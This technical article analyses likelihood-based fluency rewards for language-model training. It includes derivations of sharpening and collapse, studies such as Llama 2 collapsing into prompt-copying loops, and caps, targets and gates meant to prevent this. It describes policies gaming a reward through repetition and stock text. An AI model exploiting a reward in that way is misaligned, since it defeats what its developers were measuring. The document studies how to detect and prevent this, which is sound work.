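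That study tested the check on 48 combinations of model and conditioning method, including prompting, further training and steering. Each combination produced 1,000 continuations for each target concept, such as "carrot". Another language model, OLMo2-13B, computed the perplexities, and a larger model graded fluency from 0 to 2. Its grades agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on about 1,200 samples (kappa of 0.62).

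Across the 48 averages, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. The type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Many of the failures in this experiment were repetitions of the target concept, which the ratio detects directly. According to the study, the ratio may miss subtler faults.

Perplexity can carry information about fluency even when the correlation between them is zero. Correlation measures a steady trend, so it can be zero if fluency rises and then falls as likelihood increases. The individual continuations fit this explanation. The continuation with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, repeats "carrots are carrot" six times. The one with the next lowest, only slightly higher at 5.15, consists of two plain and correct sentences about carrots and vitamin A.

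Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, propose to correct perplexity for repetition. They evaluate texts that explain a computer model's decision, such as its assessment of a loan applicant. Their Fluency-Diversity Rate is

score = D² / ln(perplexity)

where D, as in Li and colleagues' reward, is the ratio of distinct to total word sequences, here of two words each. The denominator is the negated mean log-likelihood. Squaring D makes repetition more costly.

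In their worked example, a monotonous list of factors had a perplexity of 4.65 and a connected explanation had 15.10, so perplexity alone favors the list. The list had a D of 0.62 and the explanation 0.92, which gives scores of 0.25 and 0.31 and reverses the order. Applied to the carrot study's five sample continuations, with punctuation and capitals ignored, the formula gives these results:

| Continuation | Perplexity | D | Score |
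|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The formula moves the repetitive text from first place to last by a wide margin. The other four texts, all well formed, stay in the same order. The short question about the carrot contains no error but still scores half as much as the sentences about vitamin A.

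The correction also fails to penalize varied but empty text. Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph of tautologies, including "the outcome is what it is", to show that standard text measures can reward meaningless writing. With a D of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37, it scores 0.31 on their own formula, the same as the good explanation. The score also grows without limit as perplexity approaches 1. This would matter more in training than in evaluation, because a policy could raise its score by reciting a famous passage that the scoring model has memorized.

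### Hard cases

The question about the carrot's sound is a correct sentence, but it scores badly because one word is unexpected. SLOR, which adjusts for word frequency, would help with a rare word such as "Tuvalu" but not with a common word in an unexpected place. The low score comes from the sentence's content, so a fluency reward based on likelihood would push the policy towards a more ordinary question.

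Likelihood is most useful when the order of words is wrong, because almost every word then becomes harder to predict. It also responds to the order of sentences. When Cedro and Martens shuffled the sentences of the connected explanation, its perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89. Shuffling the monotonous list raised its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, which was still far lower than that of the explanation in its proper order. Comparing likelihoods can therefore reveal damage between two versions of the same text but miss it between texts that differ in style.

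The cliché "At the end of the day, it is what it is" is fluent, so its high likelihood correctly reflects its fluency, but it may score above a more informative sentence that is also fluent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", which is a reasonable reply in a conversation but a poor one if a chatbot gives it on every turn. A reward that scores each answer separately can't detect this kind of repetition.

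In one of Holtzman and colleagues' samples, a report on stranded whales gradually turns into a passage about birds. The sample came from the sampling method whose average perplexity was closest to that of human text. A normal level of likelihood therefore does not guarantee that a text is true or even consistent.

Poets use unusual word combinations on purpose, and readers accept sentences in a poem that they would reject elsewhere. The carrot study found the same problem in prose, where models trained on literary examples produced ornate, fluent text with high perplexity. A line's fame also affects its score. A scoring model was probably trained on many copies of Emily Dickinson's "Hope is the thing with feathers" and will predict it easily, but it would give a low score to a new line with equally strange imagery.

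### The range that carries information

Likelihood is most informative about fluency when it is low. GPT-2 gave perplexities of about 2,100 for the garbled names and 18 for the reasonable continuation. A reward that separates such texts works as intended, except that it also penalizes the occasional rare name or unusual image.

Likelihood is a much weaker guide to quality when it is close to that of human text. Meister and colleagues collected ratings for stories that a version of GPT-2 had written with nine different sampling settings. Average perplexity under that model ranged from 7.1 to 25.7 across the settings, while average ratings stayed between 4.09 and 4.15. Human stories received 4.12. These averages cover many stories and several criteria, so they could hide differences between individual texts. They also conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that raters strongly disliked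 unrestricted samples. Even so, they give little reason to expect that lowering a decent text's perplexity from 20 to 10 will improve it.

Zhang and colleagues also had raters compare pairs of texts with the same total log-likelihood. Raters preferred samples from a method that favors probable tokens at each step to samples from unrestricted generation, so something other than total likelihood affected their judgments. In another experiment, the researchers built a generator that favored high-likelihood texts but discarded everything above the turning point. It performed worse than all the ordinary sampling methods they tested, so discarding those texts was not enough to make likelihood a good guide to quality among the rest.

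Text with very high likelihood tends to be repetitive. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) reports a nearly linear relation between repetition and the logarithm of perplexity, and finds that repeated sentences become negligible above a threshold perplexity. It also cites evidence that people prefer perplexity to be neither too high nor too low. Quality can start to decline at a perplexity somewhat below the human average. The turning point in the ratings is about 7, compared with 12.38 for Holtzman and colleagues' human web text, although the two studies used texts of different lengths.

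None of these numbers is a general threshold. The correct sentences about vitamin A had a perplexity of 5.15 under OLMo2-13B, so they would be classed as suspiciously predictable under a limit of 7 taken from GPT-2. Perplexity also depends on the length of the text. In Cedro and Martens' example, the first sentence of the connected explanation had a perplexity of 118 on its own, while the whole text had a perplexity of 15. The opening sentence of the list, a fluent statement of the model's prediction, had a perplexity of 491.

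The likelihood range of good text also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used one cutoff for all prompts and found that it removed almost no samples for some prompts. For others, it removed nearly half and left only the worse ones. A developer would therefore need to know how likely good text is for the same kind of prompt, at a similar length and under the same scoring model. Likelihood well below that level often indicates broken language, while likelihood well above it more often indicates repetition, copying or stock phrases.

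## What training on a likelihood reward does to a model

Most of the texts in the studies of likelihood and quality came from people, or from models that had not been trained to produce more likely text. Training on a fluency reward keeps changing the model as long as some of its texts score higher than others. A short derivation gives the policy that would earn the most reward, and training pushes the model toward that policy. Experiments show how far the model moves and what its text looks like afterwards.

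### The policy that earns the most

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-likelihoods are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the policy gives each answer y a probability q(y), and p(y) is its probability under the scoring model, the policy earns on average

expected log-likelihood = Σ q(y) log p(y)

The expected reward is a weighted average of the three log-likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of −0.69, and moving any probability to B or C lowers its expected reward. The same holds for the set of all possible texts, so the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely text, or on several texts if they tie.

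Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". Even if a reward matched human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the best policy would write only the top-scoring one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that flawed rewards do not fully explain why language models lose variety even under careful tuning.

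Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for a translation system to keep a full distribution over translations, though they grant that there is a case for needing only one good translation of each sentence. A model with a full distribution also carries information about its own uncertainty, and the single most likely output is frequently poor. The second reason matters more for a fluency reward, because the most likely texts are often empty or repetitive.

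Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight changes the best policy completely. The objective becomes

Σ q(y) log p(y) + H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

The two sums combine into Σ q(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], which is the negative of the KL divergence between the policy and the scoring model. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is a copy of the scoring model. In the example, a policy that always answers A gets −0.69 plus an entropy of zero. A policy that copies the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets −1.03 plus an entropy of 1.03, for a total of zero, the maximum.

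*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes this contrast for models that write melodies and molecules. The researchers' simplest method added the log-probability under a frozen copy of the model to a task reward. They noted that the best policy for this sum is deterministic, so after training they had to restore randomness by sampling in proportion to the exponentials of the model's value estimates. Their alternative, taken from a branch of control theory called KL control, also subtracted the log-probability under the policy. This extra term is the entropy bonus, and it makes the best policy random rather than deterministic.

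### A fluency reward together with a KL penalty

Many training recipes include a KL penalty already. Let the fluency reward have weight a and the KL penalty weight b, and let the reference model also serve as the scoring model. The objective is

a Σ q(y) log p(y) − b KL(q, p)

Four steps lead to the best policy:

1. By the result above, −b KL(q, p) equals b Σ q(y) log p(y) + b H(q).
2. Adding the fluency reward gives (a + b) Σ q(y) log p(y) + b H(q).
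3. Dividing by b does not change which policy is best and gives (1 + a/b) Σ q(y) log p(y) + H(q).
4. Moving the factor inside the logarithm gives Σ q(y) log p(y)^(1 + a/b) + H(q).

The last line is the objective with the entropy bonus again, with p(y)^(1 + a/b) in place of p(y). The best policy is therefore

q(y) = p(y)^(1 + a/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights the exponent is 2. The squares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, their sum is 0.38, and dividing by it gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rounding.

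| Objective | A | B | C | Expected log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone, or fluency reward plus equal entropy bonus | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.03 | 1.03 |
| Fluency reward and KL penalty, a = b | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fluency reward and KL penalty, a = 9b | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | −0.70 | 0.04 |
| Fluency reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, state the same result for a fluency weight of 1, where the exponent is 1 + 1/b, and call the effect sharpening. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into a likelihood part and an entropy part, each with its own weight. Setting the likelihood weight to a + b and the entropy weight to b gives the same formula.

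According to Slocum and colleagues, KL weights in practice are usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With those weights, a summed fluency reward with a weight of 1 would produce exponents between 11 and 101, which is close to having no KL penalty. A fluency weight of 0.005, the value used in dual learning, would produce an exponent of only 1.05 with a KL weight of 0.1.

The exponent applies to the probability of a whole text, so its effect is larger than the three-answer example suggests. The biased coin from the previous section lands heads 60% of the time, so a sequence of 100 flips typically has about 60 heads. Squaring the probability of every such sequence and rescaling raises the typical number to 69, and an exponent of 10 raises it to 98. Sharpening thus moves the policy out of the typical set and towards the all-heads sequence.

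Sharpening whole texts also differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The scoring model gives the first opening a probability of 0.6 and follows it with any of ten equally probable endings. It gives the second opening a probability of 0.4 and always follows it with the same ending. Squaring and rescaling the token probabilities raises the first opening from 0.6 to 0.69. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers lowers the first opening to 0.18, because its probability is split among ten answers at 0.06 each. A fluency reward on whole texts therefore favors openings with few likely continuations, such as the start of a stock reply.

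### How the reward differs from the penalty

The first step of the derivation shows that a KL penalty already includes a fluency reward of weight b, scored by the reference model, and an entropy term of equal weight that counteracts it. Adding a separate fluency reward increases the weight on likelihood but not on entropy.

The fluency reward and the KL penalty conflict as soon as the policy leaves its starting point. If the policy in the example moves a tenth of its probability from B to A, its expected log-likelihood rises by 0.05, which raises the fluency reward, while the KL penalty for the change is 0.03. The penalty pulls the policy back only as far as the reference model, but the fluency reward keeps pushing until the policy produces only the likeliest text.

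Korbak and colleagues offer a helpful way to read the combination. For any reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight b is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(reward(y)/b) / Z

Training on a reward with a KL penalty toward a reference model can be compared to Bayesian inference, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. When the fluency reward comes from the reference model itself, the evidence only repeats the prior. The policy then keeps the same ranking of texts but puts more probability on the ones already ranked highest.

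A separate scoring model can change which text is most likely. If s(y) is the probability it gives a text, the best policy is proportional to p(y) × s(y)^(a/b), so a text needs to be probable under both models. Suppose the scoring model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights, the best policy gives them 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, making B more likely than A. However, if both models favor the same stock phrase, multiplying their probabilities makes that phrase even more likely.

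A KL penalty can reduce variety even without a fluency reward. Slocum and colleagues consider a case where 80% of people prefer one of two answers to which the reference model assigns equal probability. They calculate that, with a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. In their experiments, a model trained on human preferences in this way wrote well-formed stories about a doctor but frequently gave her the same name. Sharpening may therefore first appear as similarity across many good answers, which a developer would miss by reading one answer at a time.

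### Why a second quality score does not restore variety

*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that also rewarding a varied vocabulary cannot prevent collapse as long as both scores grade one text at a time. The paper is about evaluation, where researchers often report perplexity together with token entropy (here, the variety of words within a single text), each averaged over many samples. For any two such scores, a generator that produces at most two different texts can reach every best possible combination of the averages.

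In the proof, each possible text is a point whose coordinates are its perplexity and token entropy. A generator's average scores are a weighted average of these points, so they lie within the shape that the outermost points enclose. The best combinations lie on the edge of that shape, and any position on an edge is a weighted average of at most two points. A generator that alternates between two fluent documents with a rich vocabulary would thus get the best possible combination of the two scores.

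During training, a penalty for repeated words, like the D in Li and colleagues' reward, can keep the policy from gaining reward by looping within an answer. But it doesn't encourage the policy to write a different answer the next time. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties do, because they depend on how the policy spreads its probability, which can't be computed from the text alone.

### Short answers and endless loops

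The likeliest text depends on the reward formula. Each token lowers a summed log-likelihood, so this formula rewards stopping early. Suppose the scoring model gives a probability of 0.01 to ending the text immediately. An empty answer then scores −4.6, while a natural 20-token answer with a mean log-probability of −2 per token scores −40. Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect without any training. They drew up to 50 answers to each school mathematics question from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and kept the one with the highest summed log-likelihood. This favored short answers that skipped the written-out reasoning, and accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew.

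Using mean log-likelihood as the reward removes the penalty for length but lets a policy raise its reward by repeating itself. If a policy writes 20 ordinary tokens with log-probabilities of −2 each, then repeats them with log-probabilities of −0.05 each, the mean rises from −2 to −1.025.

| Repeated tokens after the first 20 | Summed log-likelihood | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −2.00 |
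| 20 | −41 | −1.03 |
| 100 | −45 | −0.38 |
| 300 | −55 | −0.17 |
| 980 | −89 | −0.09 |

If the reward is the sum of the token log-probabilities, each repeat of a passage lowers it slightly. If the reward is their mean, the first repeat nearly halves the penalty for unpredictable text in the passage, and each further repeat reduces it more. The policy then gets the most reward by never ending the text, so it repeats the passage until it reaches the maximum length.

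The value of −0.05 is invented, but language models do assign very high probabilities to text that has started to repeat. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect on a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens already had a higher probability than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they leveled off.

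Xu and colleagues suspect that the model repeats sentences because copying from context is an easy way to predict the next word. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, the model can copy "oranges" because it followed "I love" earlier. Copying is often correct, as with names and set phrases, so learning to copy improves a language model's predictions. Repetitive training data does not explain the habit, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training corpus directly repeat the one before.

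They also found that sentences with a higher initial probability rose in probability faster when repeated and reached a higher maximum. The two effects of a fluency reward therefore reinforce each other. The reward first moves the policy towards more predictable sentences, and repeating those sentences earns the most reward.

### How training finds the loop

Training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes produces, and only about one in 500 of the unrestricted samples in Holtzman and colleagues' test ended in a loop. But a single loop is enough for training to start reinforcing looping. Suppose seven of eight sampled texts have a mean log-likelihood of −2 and the eighth loops and scores −0.5. GRPO gives the loop an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The update makes the loop much more probable and all seven ordinary texts slightly less probable. Shorter repeats, such as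 one duplicated sentence, are probably more frequent, and reinforcing them can gradually lead to loops.

Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages large when little reward is left to gain. Rewards of −3, −2 and −1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of −0.21, −0.20 and −0.19. Even when every sample in a group is a near-perfect loop, the policy learns to prefer the most predictable one.

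A KL penalty can keep loops rare if its weight, b, is large enough relative to the fluency weight, a. When the reward is the summed log-likelihood, the best policy is proportional to p(y)^(1 + a/b), where p is the reference model. When the reward is the mean log-likelihood, the best policy is proportional to p(y) × exp((a/b) × mean log-likelihood), and the share of loops can rise abruptly as a/b increases. Suppose one in 500 of the reference model's texts loops with a mean of −0.2, and all the others have a mean of −2. Under the mean reward, loops then make up 1.2% of the best policy's texts if a equals b, 94% if a is five times b, and practically all of them if a is ten times b, as it is with a fluency weight of 1 and a customary KL weight of 0.1.

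### Llama 2 trained on likelihood

The most direct experiment comes from Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. When a language model writes a long text, small errors enter the context and lead to further errors. They found that the log-likelihood of the model's own text fell as the text grew longer, while that of human text did not. Training the model to imitate more human text hardly helped, so rewarding the likelihood of whole texts seemed like a possible fix.

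The policy was Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers cut Wikipedia passages into a prompt of 64 tokens and a human continuation of up to 320.
2. The policy wrote its own continuation of each prompt, also up to 320 tokens long.
3. A frozen copy of the original model computed the mean log-likelihood of the continuation, which was the whole reward.
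4. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusted the policy.

For the evaluation, the policy wrote continuations of up to 700 tokens. A larger Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, judged whether each continuation was natural. Given a human-written article as an example, it answered yes or no on whether a human had also written the continuation.

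| Text | Mean log-likelihood | Perplexity | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human continuations | −1.95 | 7.0 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 before training, random sampling | −2.28 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 before training, greedy decoding | −0.26 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 after training on likelihood | −0.19 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The policy's likelihood had to increase by 0.33 to match that of human text, but the reward kept favoring higher likelihood, and training raised it by another 1.76. The trained policy's texts had an even higher likelihood than greedily decoded text, and the judge accepted almost none of them. The next section describes a version of the reward that targets the likelihood of human text, which avoided this collapse.

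One of the published samples continues an article about the Alexander Briggs House, a stone house in Illinois. The prompt breaks off at "The house's design". The trained policy writes that the design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House", copies the prompt's introduction word for word, states again that the house inspired its own design, and repeats this cycle until the text ends. In a second sample, about a television episode, the policy repeats material from the prompt in the same way. Before training, the model continued the first prompt with varied and apparently invented details, including a book of 45 architectural styles that had inspired the builder.

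Repeating the prompt fits a reward based on mean likelihood. If a policy invents a passage and loops it, the first pass is hard to predict and lowers the mean. The prompt is already in the scoring model's context, so even the first copy is easy to predict. Without access to the prompt, the scoring model would have given the first copy a lower likelihood, but later copies would have been just as easy to predict.

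The experiment supports only limited conclusions. It used one model, now three years old, and no human raters. The judge classified only 73% of the human continuations as human. With an earlier version of its instructions, which lacked the example, it gave human text very low scores, and Rita and colleagues warn that the wording strongly affects the results. They consider the scores useful mainly for detecting extreme cases such as a degenerate policy. A fall from 0.20 to 0.01, together with samples that plainly loop, is such a case, but the scores would be weak evidence about a small change in fluency.

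They also reported results for the version of the policy with the highest reward on held-out prompts. When high rewards are misleading, selecting by reward tends to pick the most damaged version. The published results do not include naturalness scores from earlier in training, so they don't show whether the text improved before it collapsed, or at what likelihood it began to get worse.

The paper has two inconsistencies. It prints the reward with a minus sign, so maximizing it would lower the likelihood, but according to the text the policy should maximize likelihood. The measured rise to −0.19 agrees with the text. The list of training settings also gives a KL weight of 0.3 for the run without a KL penalty and a weight of zero for a run with one. These two entries were probably swapped. If not, the collapse happened despite a penalty.

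### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which trained models on programming problems with rewards computed without checking the code. One of these rewards favored low token entropy, which means the model is nearly certain of each next token. Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 16.6% after about 30 training steps and settled at 13.9% by step 160. Responses degenerated and grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the maximum length, while the model's output entropy approached zero.

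Adding a KL penalty made the final result worse. Accuracy peaked at 15.8% after 20 steps and ended at 8.3%, with responses of about 8,174 tokens. This doesn't contradict the derivation, in which a penalty with a small weight still permits an almost complete collapse, but it suggests that adding a penalty isn't enough to protect a model. The experiment is similar to Rita and colleagues' but not equivalent, because the reward came from the changing policy's own certainty and not from a frozen scoring model. Still, the drift to maximum length is expected with a reward averaged over tokens.

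Likelihood can also rise when training doesn't reward it. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), several training methods rewarded a model for writing about a given topic, such as science. With the methods that adjust the model directly, perplexity and the variety of words both fell as training went on, and the samples shrank to repetitions of a few tokens. One sample contained only full stops. A developer who monitored only perplexity would have seen what looked like steady improvement. A fluency reward would probably have reinforced the collapse.

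Current scoring models may be less prone to loops than the small model that Xu and colleagues tested, but they still have the tendency. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, falling into a repetition loop in the code editor Cursor. The paper describes such incidents as uncommon. They matter more in training than in ordinary use, because training reinforces whatever scores well and can exploit even a rare weakness in the scoring model.

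### When more probable answers are better

Sharpening can also help. Huang and colleagues studied it as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback, on the theory that a model may assign a high likelihood to a good answer even if it rarely produces one. They tested seven models on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science questions. For each question, they sampled up to 50 answers and kept the one with the highest summed log-likelihood. This beat an ordinary random sample for every combination of model and task, and it beat greedy decoding for many of them. Correct answers tended to have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones across models and tasks.

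They then trained two of the models on the most likely of 50 answers to each question. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5 Mini and 9% for Mistral 7B, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. Phi-3.5 Mini gained only 2% on easier school mathematics, where likelihood was a much less useful guide to accuracy. These figures come from the best version of the model from each training run.

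The results concern correctness, so they don't show that the answers read better. An error in a calculation may lead to steps to which the model assigns low probability, which would make likelihood more informative for calculations than for stories or encyclopedia articles.

Choosing the likeliest of 50 samples also limits how far the model can move. A text with probability p under the original model has at most a 50 × p chance of appearing among the samples, so the selection can make it at most 50 times as probable. A loop that the model writes once in 10,000 answers could then appear in at most one answer in 200. Reinforcement learning has no such limit without a strong penalty, because it repeats the selection every round, starting from the already sharpened policy.

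## Caps, targets and decay schedules

Llama 2 collapsed because its reward kept rising after its texts had reached the likelihood of human writing. A developer can change the formula so that excess likelihood earns nothing or costs something, or lower the weight of the fluency reward as training proceeds. If m is the mean log-likelihood of a text, the basic options are:

- A cap at c pays min(m, c), so likelihood above c earns nothing more.
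- A cut-off at f pays max(m, f), so all texts below f get the same low reward.
- A target at t pays −(m − t)², so missing the target costs reward on either side.
- A decay schedule pays w × m, where the weight w falls during training.

The table applies the first three to invented texts, with c and t at −2 and f at −5.

| Text | m | Cap | Cut-off | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word salad | −7 | −7 | −5 | −25 |
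| Awkward text | −3 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Natural text | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Loop | −0.2 | −2 | −0.2 | −3.24 |

The looping text receives the highest reward under both a plain reward and a cut-off. With a cap, it ties with the natural text, and only a target ranks it below the natural text. Decay shrinks the differences in reward without changing the ranking.

Setting a maximum perplexity limits the penalty for bad text without limiting the reward for predictable text. This cut-off is easy to mistake for a cap on the reward, because programs implement both by clipping a score and because low perplexity means high likelihood.

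### A maximum perplexity

Zhou and Van de Cruys, whose policy chooses how strongly the instructions steer a diffusion language model, used a reward of this kind:

reward = 1 − clip((perplexity − 1) / (maximum − 1), 0, 1)

The clip function turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. GPT-2 computed the perplexity. The maximum was 120 for writing a sentence around ten given keywords, 500 for shortening a sentence, and 300 for reversing the sentiment of a review. With a maximum of 300, the rewards are:

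| Perplexity | Mean log-likelihood | Reward | Gain from raising the mean by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −6.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | −5.70 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 100 | −4.61 | 0.67 | 0.032 |
| 20 | −3.00 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| 1.2 | −0.18 | 0.999 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

The cut-off stops one very bad text from obscuring the differences between the others. Suppose three texts in a GRPO group have perplexities of 20, 40 and 5,000. With plain negative perplexity, the two better texts get advantages of 0.71 and 0.70, so the update barely distinguishes them. With the clipped reward, they get 0.78 and 0.63.

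At the low end, the reward keeps rising until the perplexity is 1, but more and more slowly. Perplexity is exp(−m), where m is the mean log-likelihood, so below the maximum the slope of the reward with respect to m is perplexity / (maximum − 1). The slope at a perplexity of 20 is a fifth of the slope at 100. Lowering perplexity from 300 to 20 raises the mean log-likelihood by 2.7 and the reward by 0.94, while lowering it from 20 to 1 raises the mean log-likelihood by another 3.0 but the reward by only 0.06.

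The shrinking slope acts as a soft cap, but the last 0.06 of reward still favors a loop over a natural sentence. That difference can decide the ranking when the texts are otherwise equal, and GRPO can then magnify it by dividing by the standard deviation.

Zhou and Van de Cruys's policy had little opportunity to exploit this. The eight-billion-parameter language model stayed frozen, and training changed only a small network that picked one of 13 guidance strengths at each of 30 decision points. With the learned schedules, average perplexity ranged from about 55 to 229 across tasks and settings, so the reward still changed substantially with perplexity.

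The fluency term had a large weight, between 0.3 and 0.6 of the total. It was highest for turning positive reviews negative, where accuracy was already close to 100% and there was little else to improve. For shortening sentences, the best constant guidance strength met the length requirement 76.0% of the time, with a perplexity of 301.9. A learned schedule met it 92.8% of the time, with a perplexity of 205.6. GPT-2 supplied both the training reward and the final perplexities, so the lower perplexity is weak evidence that the sentences read better. The published examples offer some support for that conclusion. Constant guidance produced a sentence with "Patterson" four times in a row, while the learned schedules mostly avoided such repetition, though one still produced "the bill bill".

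### What a cap changes

A hard cap removes the reason to prefer a loop but doesn't penalize looping. If the capped reward is the only term, a policy that only loops scores as well as any other policy whose texts all reach the cap.

A KL penalty breaks this tie in favor of ordinary text. Take the reference model from the previous section, one in 500 of whose texts loops with a mean log-likelihood of −0.2 while all the others have a mean of −2. With a fluency weight of a and a KL weight of b, the share of loops in the best policy's output is:

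| Reward | a = b | a = 5b | a = 10b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood, no cap | 1.2% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Cap at −1.5 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 23% |
| Cap at −2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Target at −2 | 0.008% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Capping the reward at the likelihood of ordinary text keeps the share of texts that loop at its original level, whatever the fluency weight. If the cap is only half a unit too high, nearly a quarter of the texts loop at the largest weight. A developer therefore needs to know fairly precisely how likely good text is under the scoring model.

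A cap on the mean also lets repetition make up for bad writing. If a policy writes 20 awkward tokens with log-probabilities of −4 and then 21 repeated ones at −0.05, the average comes to about −2 and earns the full reward. Capping each token's log-probability before averaging would prevent this, because very predictable tokens could no longer offset improbable ones.

### YoloMT: a capped reward in a full recipe

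Ben Abbes, Le and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Look Multiple Times*, describe a capped fluency reward together with the safeguards around it. Their model, YoloMT, has 450 million parameters and describes live video. Every second it writes a caption of 30 to 50 words about the last 16 seconds. It first learned to imitate captions from a much larger teacher model. GRPO then trained it on groups of eight captions with the reward

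reward = gate × (0.4 × recall + 0.3 × precision + 0.2 × quiz score) + 0.1 × fluency

Most of the teacher's captions agree on certain facts, and recall is the share of those facts that the new caption also states. Precision is the share of the new caption's claims that the teacher's captions support. The quiz score measures how well another language model answers multiple-choice questions using only the new caption.

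The scoring model is a frozen language model with 350 million parameters, which reads the caption without the video or any instruction. It measures surprise in bits per character:

b = −(sum of the base-2 logarithms of the token probabilities) / number of characters

fluency = clip((3.7250 − b) / (3.7250 − 0.9339), 0, 1)

The cap, 0.9339 bits per character, is the fifth percentile of surprise in the teacher's captions, so only the most predictable 5% of them earn the full score. The cut-off, 3.7250, is the median surprise of the same captions after a program shuffled their words. A caption with 1.5 bits per character gets (3.7250 − 1.5) / (3.7250 − 0.9339), or about 0.80. If tokens average four to five characters, the cap corresponds to a perplexity between about 13 and 25, well above that of text stuck in a loop.

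Since 95% of the teacher's captions fall short of the cap, making a typical good caption more predictable still increases its reward. The small weight limits this incentive. A caption at 1.5 bits already receives 0.08 of the possible 0.1, so reaching the cap would add 0.02. If the teacher's captions agree on ten facts, stating one more of them can add as much as 0.04.

#### Safeguards against word salad and repetition

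The capped term pays a loop in full, so other parts of the reward have to deal with repetition. The gate does most of this work:

gate = ((rating − 1) / 4) / (1 + excess repeats)

Qwen3.5-9B, the language model that also checks the facts, rates the caption's English from 1 (a list of words or broken fragments) to 5 (fluent, natural sentences). The program averages the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it, so a near-certain 5 scores higher than an uncertain one.

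Excess repeats are repeated content words beyond the fifth plus repeated pairs of neighboring words beyond the third. Ben Abbes and colleagues chose these thresholds because at most 5% of the teacher's captions exceed either one. One excess repeat halves the gate. If the weighted factual scores add up to 0.5, the rating is 4.6, the surprise is 1.5 bits and there are no excess repeats, the gate is 0.9 and the total reward is 0.53. Three excess repeats would lower the gate to 0.225 and the total to 0.19. The total would still be only 0.21 if the repetition made the caption predictable enough to earn the full fluency score.

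The gate was a response to an earlier run without one, in which the policy learned to write incoherent text full of correct facts. The additive term addresses two weaknesses of the gate. The gate only scales the factual scores, so it adds little reward for fluency when a caption contains few facts, and it relies on the judge whose scores the policy is trained to raise. The additive term uses a separate scoring model, but that model is the text-only version of the language model from which YoloMT was built, so it may share some of the policy's tendencies.

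The whole reward, including the fluency term, drops to zero if the caption is empty, exceeds 60 words, contains three identical words in a row, contains stray control symbols, or is at least as surprising as shuffled text.

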